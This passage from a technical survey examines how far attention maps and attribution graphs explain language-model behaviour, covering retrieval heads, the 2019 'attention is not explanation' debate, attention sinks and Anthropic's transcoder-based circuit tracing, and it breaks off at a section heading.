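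Retrieval heads copy information from far back in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found them with a test that hides a short statement, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. A head scores a hit when its largest attention weight falls on the needle token that the model is writing. Its retrieval score is the share of needle tokens it hits, so six hits on an eight-token needle give 0.75. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the full procedure. Computing the score takes little storage because it needs only the position of the largest weight for each head and written token. The 2024 paper also found that models derived from the same base model, such as a chat version, use the same retrieval heads, so one search may be enough for several models.

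Intervention experiments support this selection of heads, at least for copying. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) identified 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2, an open model. Masking them reduced accuracy on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. The paper overstates this result by calling it a double dissociation, which would also require a task that is impaired by masking the random heads but not by masking the retrieval heads. Without such a task, the retrieval heads might be needed for many things besides retrieval.

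Copying is also the easiest case. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the score may miss heads that retrieve meaning rather than a literal string. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore scored heads by what their output contributes to the answer. In most of the six models, removing the heads it ranked highest reduced performance more than removing those ranked highest by attention alone. Removing its top 50 heads brought performance close to zero in most of the models.

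A similar gap appears in models that process images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads by how much they attend to the right image and by how much recoverable information about it they write to the running sum. Only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model, were in the top 100 of both lists, so more than half of the heads selected from attention maps would not be among those that wrote the most information.

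Researchers have begun to use the same scores on models that reason in writing. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied how written reasoning helps Qwen and Gemma models count items in long texts, and attributed the benefit partly to more targeted retrieval. It ranked heads separately with and without reasoning, fixed the selection, and then disabled the chosen heads on inputs it had not used for the ranking. For Qwen on one task, it used 167 inputs to choose heads and 83 to test them. Testing on separate inputs guards against heads that stand out by chance, a real risk when scoring thousands of them.

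Researchers can also find such heads without maps. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt the answer, and kept only those that mattered more for retrieval than for three matched control tasks. On a model the size of Chinchilla, that kind of search takes about 12 minutes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens on the hardware assumed earlier, so there is little reason to use maps to choose heads on short prompts. At 131,072 tokens, the search would take more than a day per prompt, so a shortlist from the maps becomes much more useful.

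## How much can be concluded from an attention map?

People often read an attention map as a ranking of importance. If a model calls a film review negative and gives the word "waste" the most weight, they might conclude that it did so because of "waste". Researchers argued about this inference in 2019, mostly using networks far smaller and simpler than current language models.

### Different weights, same prediction

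In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers with one attention layer. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Each vector can carry information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer gives each text a single row of weights, one per word, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the vectors. A final layer turns that average into a prediction.

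Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and −1 if they reverse every pair. The simple network in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Task | Recurrent network: attention and gradients | Recurrent network: attention and erasure | Simple network: attention and gradients |
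|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor erasure is the true measure of importance, but those two generally agreed with each other much more than attention agreed with either.

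They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. To test this, they kept the word vectors fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. The search often found weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records determine the classification.

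This can happen, for example, if the recurrent network has already encoded the verdict in every word's vector. Suppose each vector alone would give a score of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Any attention weights that add up to one then also give −4.6, so the weights have no influence on the verdict. The word "waste" may well have caused the verdict, but earlier in the network.

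### What happens when the largest weight is removed?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a more modest standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers chose among five or ten classes, such as star ratings.

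"Is Attention Interpretable?" compared removing the largest attention weight with removing a random one, in models where each weight applies to a whole sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the largest weight changed it, and in less than 3%, only removing the random weight did. A large weight is therefore some evidence of importance, but removing it usually left the decision unchanged.

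Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. In every model with an encoder (a network that mixes information between words before the attention layer), ranking by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention weight did. In some models, the decision changed only after the weights for a large fraction of the words, which numbered in the hundreds, were removed.

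The encoder made a big difference. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the simple network and suggests that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words before attention is applied.

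### Were the alternative weights a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to reproduce only one number, the model's output, so the search's success isn't surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

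Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When attention weights hardly affect performance, they are poor evidence about whether attention explains predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

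"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points. On the diabetes records, the attention weights for negative cases already varied a lot between copies, so finding alternative weights for those cases is less impressive.

For a fairer test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions with different weights. Its training minimised

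difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention weights

where a larger *λ* pushes the weights further apart. This worked, though the weights did not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. One adversary for film reviews had an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, and its weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.693.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave weights from different models to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The F1 scores were:

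| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but the test doesn't show that the original model relied on them in the same way. The adversary's poor scores are also hard to interpret, because the adversary may have learned to store information at unusual positions, and its weights may accurately describe where it finds that information. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a fairly large *λ* for this test, so the adversary's weights were further from the original weights than in the example above.

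It seems that a trained adversary can be found for some tasks but not others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different attention weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that how much an attention map shows depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation that helps a user make sense of a prediction need not be unique. Someone who wants to know what the model computed needs a faithful explanation, and for that purpose the adversarial attention maps are a reason for caution. This seems right, although it gives attention maps a weaker role than people usually do.

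### Which arguments apply to deep transformers?

These studies measured correlations in particular recurrent classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers in a language model. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads and layers might behave differently. They also noted that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for language models, because almost any edit can change which of many thousands of tokens comes next.

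The equal-weights test doesn't transfer well to transformers either. A recurrent classifier still mixes information between words when its attention is uniform. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so the model can't work without it, though a particular head may well be unnecessary.

The argument about mixing is stronger for large models. In the 2019 classifiers, one encoder mixed the words before one attention layer. In a model with 80 layers, a head in layer 60 draws on vectors that 59 earlier layers have mixed. The argument for fair alternatives also still applies, because weights that the model could never compute are weak evidence about the weights it did compute. Training an adversary at the scale of Chinchilla would be very expensive, so researchers mostly have to rely on interventions in the existing model.

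### A large weight on a short vector

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and "John" a weight of 0.2, but the value vector at "Mary" has length 0.1 and the one at "John" has length 2.0. Their contributions then have lengths

"Mary": 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

"John": 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40

"John" contributes five times as much despite having a quarter of the weight. Trained models do have long vectors at positions with little weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) plots weights against vector lengths and points out that this could be useful to a model, because tokens with long vectors always have some effect and the model can use the weights to select others.

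*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing the attention weight *α* with ‖*αf*(*x*)‖, the length of the vector *αf*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the token's vector after the head's value and output matrices are applied. This takes little extra work to calculate. The paper applied the measure to BERT, a 2018 Google model that, unlike current chatbots, lets every token attend to both earlier and later ones. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on special marker tokens, but by the new measure those tokens contributed little.

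Measuring each token's contribution by the length of its vector leaves out direction. If two tokens contribute (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), each scores 0.4, although their sum is zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. Vector length describes what a head adds to the running sum better than attention weights do, but it doesn't show how the addition affects the answer.

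### Many maps can give the same output

Even a head's exact output may not determine its attention weights. Suppose each value vector has only one entry, and the values at "Mary", "met" and "John" are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do (0.5, 0, 0.5). Later layers receive the same number whether the head gives most of its weight to "met" or none.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version. Let *a* be a row of *n* weights and *T* the table of the *n* value vectors, each with *dᵥ* entries, so that the head's output is *aT*. Adding a change *ã* to the weights leaves the output the same if

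*ãT* = 0

and the weights still add up to one if the entries of *ã* add up to zero. That makes *dᵥ* + 1 equations for *n* unknowns, so there are nonzero solutions whenever *n* is greater than *dᵥ* + 1. The softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. For a head with 128 entries per value and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the weights can change in at least 895 independent directions without affecting the output.

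Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads are 64 entries wide, effective attention matches the ordinary weights for texts of up to 64 tokens and differs from them more as texts get longer. In the middle layers, a peak of attention to BERT's separator token disappeared when they used effective attention.

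In the small example, effective attention can't show which of the two maps the head computed. It turns both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) into about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), because the result depends only on the value vectors and the head's output. The new weights also don't add up to one, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, efficient attention, which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

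The proof also allows weights that the head could never produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them from queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a query of 128 entries can vary a row in at most 128 independent ways, however long the prompt. Most of the alternatives in the proof are therefore weights the head can't produce, much like those Jain and Wallace chose by hand. The proof shows that not every difference between two maps reflects a difference in what the model does, but it doesn't make the actual map meaningless.

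### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put it on the first token of the prompt, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of heads giving most of their weight to the first token was about 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. At least in this family, larger models have a larger share of maps whose most prominent feature is unrelated to the content of the prompt.

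Attention sinks still matter to the computation. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on long texts, keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Once the opening tokens dropped out, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to more than 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens as well brought it down to 5.4, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.6. The model's predictions therefore depended on having tokens in those positions, but hardly on which tokens they were.

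Tests that set attention weights to zero can be hard to interpret. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.90 on the first token and 0.05 each on "Mary" and "John". If a researcher removes the first token's weight and rescales the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, the weights on "Mary" and "John" rise to 0.50 each. The output may change a great deal because their contributions are ten times as large, even though the first token carried no information about the answer.

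Sinks also affect maps that combine several layers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found that attention rollout on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, often highlighted punctuation and the special token at the start of the sentence instead of words that express an opinion. This shows what users of such maps are likely to see, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness because the study judged explanations largely by whether the highlighted words looked sensible.

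### Mixed tokens and missing layers

Brunner and colleagues studied how far tokens mix in BERT by estimating how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position. A position's own token usually contributed the most, but its share fell steadily with depth. A token can contribute the most and still have a small share, since one that supplies 20% outranks 80 others that supply 1% each. The word at a position is therefore a reasonable guide to its vector in early layers but a poorer one in later layers.

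Attention maps don't include feed-forward layers, which hold about 43 billion of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. If a model has to name the sport that Honus Wagner played, a map can show that a head at the end of the prompt attended to the position of his name, but not whether a feed-forward layer had already added the sport to that position or a later one will supply it.

Two runs can also have similar maps and different outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, which it sometimes uses anyway. One hypothesis was that the model fails when it pays less attention to the words "Do not". On the prompts where most failures occurred, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 in both successes and failures, while the forbidden word received 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. These weights are averaged over heads,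 so a few heads might still behave differently, but no one could have predicted from the average map which runs would fail.

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging all heads gives a sink as much say as a head that copies the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, scores part *j* of the prompt as

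score of *j* = Σ *θₕ* × (weight that head *h* gives to *j*)

Researchers find the coefficients *θ* by deleting parts of many example prompts, measuring how much less probable the model's response becomes, and adjusting *θ* until the scores predict those effects.

Suppose one attention head gives 0.6 of its weight to a decisive sentence and 0.1 to the opening words, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.9. The plain average of the two heads is 0.31 for the decisive sentence and 0.50 for the opening words. If training instead sets the heads' coefficients to 1 and 0, the scores become 0.6 and 0.1.

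Llama-3.1-8B would need 1,024 coefficients, one for each head. The deletions are done once for each model. After that, scoring a new answer takes about one forward pass to obtain the weights, compared with 1,000 for a typical LIME explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that delete parts of the prompt many times for each answer. They also improved answers by using AT2 to remove unimportant passages from the context of questions.

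Learning a coefficient for each attention head is probably the best available way to turn attention maps into scores for parts of the input, because the scores are compared with the effects of interventions during training. But the coefficients are the same for every prompt, so the scores may fail on a task where different heads matter. Adding up separate scores for each part also can't represent interactions, such as the way "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". For a single important answer, deleting a few parts of the input and observing the effect is still a useful check.

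### Reading the map as a covariance

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, try to recover a causal graph of the tokens from a single map. If *A* is the attention map and *V* the values, the head's output is *AV*. When the values at different tokens are uncorrelated and vary equally, the covariance of the outputs is

*C* = *AAᵀ*

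A covariance table shows which quantities rise and fall together, and it is all that some causal discovery algorithms need.

For the map of "Mary met John" in the previous section, this gives a correlation of 0.93 between "Mary" and "John" and 0.44 between "met" and "John". Holding "Mary" fixed lowers the second correlation to 0.34. If it had fallen to about zero, the algorithm would have deleted the link between "met" and "John". Rohekar and colleagues use an algorithm that, like FCI, allows for hidden common causes.

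The method makes the strong assumptions that a causal process with linear effects and normally distributed noise underlies each text, and that independence in the data reflects missing links in the graph. It also assumes that the values are uncorrelated across tokens, which Rohekar and colleagues justify with the central limit theorem. But that theorem concerns the shape of a distribution and wouldn't by itself make the values of two related words uncorrelated.

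The theorem also assumes that each token's final vector represents that same token. This suits BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, but current language models learn to predict the next token at each position, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even if every assumption held, the graph would describe the process that produced the text, which may not match how the model uses the text.

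In *CLEAR*, an earlier and more cautious paper from the same group, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) say they do not claim that a recommendation model learns causal graphs. They use the graph to propose which films in a person's history led to a recommendation, then delete those films and rerun the model, stopping when the recommendation changes. A baseline that searched by attention weight needed three times as many forward passes.

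Rohekar and colleagues applied the same idea to film reviews with BERT. The table shows the average number of tokens in the explanation.

| Method | 20-token reviews | 60-token reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weights | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| Attention weights, checked against the score | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Causal graph | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The graph seems to be a good way to choose what to delete. But the comparison includes only attention-based methods, so it doesn't show whether the graph beats a search guided by gradients or erasure. The standard versions of BERT are small, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and so is the film recommender. Rohekar and colleagues expect the method to become more accurate as models improve, but they did not test it on a large language model.

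### What would show that a pattern is a cause?

To test whether an attention pattern causes an answer, a researcher has to change the pattern and leave the rest of the head alone, as in the experiment that blocked only the induction pattern. A fuller test could use the name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend mainly from the end of the example sentence to "Mary".

1. Keep the value vectors and exchange the weights on "Mary" and "John". If the pattern matters, the score for "Mary" should fall relative to the score for "John".
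2. Keep the original weights and exchange the value vectors at the two names. If the heads copy whatever they find at the position with the most weight, the answer should again move towards "John".
3. Make the same exchanges in other heads and on new sentences. If any disturbance of that size has the same effect, the result says little about these heads.

Exchanging attention weights keeps their total at one and leaves the attention sink unchanged, which avoids the problem with setting weights to zero. Each exchange takes one forward pass, so the test is practical even in a very large model once a researcher has a short list of heads. The researcher should also predict the direction of the change, because an intervention can also lower the right answer's score merely by damaging the model.

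If changing an attention pattern doesn't change the model's answer, the pattern may still have mattered, since other heads can compensate. Testing for this would require changing those heads' patterns at the same time. If the answer does change, the pattern is one cause among several. Explaining why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" would also require interventions on the earlier heads that reduce their attention to "John".

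## Which other methods are used inside the largest models, and what do they miss?

An attention map shows where a head draws information from, but not what the information is or what the feed-forward layers do with it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, try to trace both with attribution graphs, which show the estimated influences among learned features, inputs and outputs on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size and describes it as its lightweight model, so it was probably not the company's largest.

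### Replacing neurons with learned features

Because graphs of neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers using features that are mostly inactive. The features at each layer read the running sum *x*:

*a* = JumpReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x*)

*W*ₑₙ꜀ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the feed-forward output at its own layer and at every later one. Training minimises the squared error in those outputs plus a penalty for active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer.

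The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an error of 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with this transcoder, the most probable next token stayed the same in half of their tests. They left out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than average.

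To study a particular prompt, the researchers take the part of each layer's output that the replacement network doesn't reproduce and add it back as a constant. The replacement's output then matches the original model's exactly. Because this correction guarantees the match, the match doesn't show that the two networks reach the answer in the same way.

### Why hold the attention weights fixed?

One feature can influence another through an attention head, and the head's weights themselves depend on the features. Suppose a feature at "Mary" has an activation of 3, a head at the end of the sentence gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6, and each unit that arrives adds 0.5 to a later feature. The contribution is

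3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

If the weight stays at 0.6, doubling the activation doubles the contribution to 1.8. In the real model, doubling the activation might also raise the weight to 0.8, which would make the contribution 2.4 and leave less weight for the other tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights, and the divisors used in layer normalisation, at their values on the original prompt. The direct influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is then

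influence = *aₛ* × *wₛₜ*

where *aₛ* is the activation of *s* and *wₛₜ* is a constant for that prompt. A feature's total input, before the threshold, is the sum of the influences on it. Attribution patching only assumes linearity, whereas here the direct influences really are linear, though only in a model whose attention can't react.

Tracing takes roughly one backward pass per active feature. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would take about 4,700 backward passes. For longer prompts, the researchers can start from the output and trace only the most influential features.

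### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each influence and rescale the influences on each feature to sum to one. If *A* is the matrix of these values, the total influence along paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, the same sum that CAGE calculates for sentences. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the choice of threshold had the following effect, where the completeness score measures how much of the input to influential nodes the graph accounts for.

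| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the calculation ignores signs, it keeps features that suppress an answer, which CAGE would discard. But it can also make inputs that cancel each other out look important. If a feature receives inputs of +5, −5 and +1, the first two each get 45% of the credit and the third gets 9%, although the first two cancel out and the net result is +1.

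A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers group features with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. More computing power would speed up the tracing, but they would still have to decide which features belong together.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use both a two-step inference and a shortcut.

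Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, because the researchers could predict the answer the swap would produce.

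The researchers also studied how Haiku writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

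### How much do the interventions confirm?

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they seem. The researchers change a feature's contributions up to a chosen layer while holding the feed-forward outputs there and the attention weights fixed. If A activates B in the graph, suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B, because the experiment keeps the same linear connection between them. The informative result is whether the change then affects C and the final answer as the graph predicts.

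Ameisen and colleagues also usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its activation because setting it to zero has too little effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Effects on the model's answer are therefore better evidence than effects on nearby features, but a large change to a feature may put the model into a state that never occurs normally.

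In a more systematic test, researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. So the graphs seem useful for deciding what to test, though many individual arrows could still be wrong.

One layer after a change, the resulting shifts in the replacement model and the original 18-layer model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the difference grew over later layers. Transcoders with more features reproduced the original outputs better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of effects in later layers and much worse at predicting their size. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement works like the original.

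### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. Their published examples come from the successes, and even those describe only a small part of what the model computes.

One reason for failure is reconstruction error, the part of each layer's output that the transcoder misses. The graph represents this part as an error node, which influences later features but has no inputs. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features for refusing the request, but the researchers couldn't trace where those features came from.

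A graph also leaves out inactive features, which may matter because something has suppressed them. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a name it recognises, a researcher has to know why these features are inactive. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" can reveal them, but only if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

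Training the transcoder is the other main obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate what it would take for two open models from Google's Gemma 2 family:

| Model explained | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

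Training a transcoder for the larger model takes 18 times as much computation, because it needs more features, more training text and more parameters per feature. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the transcoder in the second row would have about 380 billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the model it explains. Each feature needs so many parameters because it can write to every later layer.

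Researchers trained Haiku's transcoder on about 16 billion tokens. If each of its 30 million features had as many parameters as in the 9-billion-parameter estimate, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of the number used to train Chinchilla. The true figure depends on Haiku's unpublished dimensions. Once the transcoder is trained, researchers can use it on any number of prompts, but they have to train a new one for each model.

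### Why did the head look there?

Attribution graphs with fixed attention weights don't show how the model computed those weights. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows features for "Sally" making that word a more likely output, but not why an attention head attended to "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows Haiku copying the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

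Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap by decomposing the attention score before the softmax. The score depends on the running sums at two tokens, and each running sum is approximately a sum of features. The score is therefore approximately a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ *aᵢ bⱼ* (*uᵢ*ᵀ *W vⱼ*)

Here *aᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the activation and vector of a feature at the token that attends, *bⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the same quantities for a feature at the other token, and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. Terms for the bias and the reconstruction error make the sum exact. If 200 features are active at each token, one score sums over 40,000 feature pairs, so the researchers look at the pairs that contribute most.

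Researchers also have to identify which heads carried each influence. If information can pass through any of 64 heads, or bypass them all, in each of ten layers, there are more than 10¹⁸ routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. But this loses the transcoder's main advantage, which was that influences through the feed-forward layers were linear.

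In the multiple-choice question, the important attention heads attended to tokens with features for "correct answer". Changing those features at the different options confirmed that the heads use them to choose the letter. These heads resemble the "correct letter" heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, but the new method also identifies a feature they attend to. The researchers could not fully explain how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

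The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. When the researchers weakened a feature for yellow and added one for red, only where the heads compute their queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

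The decomposition still doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the weight also depends on other tokens' scores. If one token has a score of 3 and the only other token has a score of 1, the first gets 88% of the weight. If the other token's score is 5, the first gets only 12%, even though the explanation of its own score is the same. Kamath and colleagues can decompose the other tokens' scores too, but they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter.

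Self-repair also complicates the tests. To stop Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", the researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They look for small sets of interpretable dimensions in which queries and keys match. Lieberum and colleagues had a similar aim when they extracted the three dimensions from Chinchilla's heads.

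### Do circuits need learned features at all?

There would be no need to train a replacement for ordinary neurons if they gave equally small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of a feed-forward layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller.

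The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though "managers" is closer to the verb. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to choose the neurons in the circuit, and another 40 pairs to test them. They first replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation, then replaced only those inside it.

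Relevance patching found circuits of about 200 neurons that passed two tests almost perfectly. Averaging the other neurons preserved the model's preference, while averaging the circuit itself nearly eliminated it. These circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Relevance patching needed one backward pass per prompt, while the integrated gradients baseline needed ten.

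This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoder features did much better than neurons on every measure they used, but the two groups tested different things. Ameisen and colleagues set all weakly active neurons to zero, then measured how well the rest reproduced the model's outputs and how easy they were to interpret. Arora and colleagues looked for the few neurons that control one grammatical choice, and compared them with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. A circuit can have few neurons even if some of them are hard to interpret.

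They also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is good evidence that the two-step inference is not an artefact of transcoders, and it makes neurons a sensible first choice when nobody has trained a transcoder for the model. However, the tests only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the attribution method still holds attention weights fixed.

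### Results on open models

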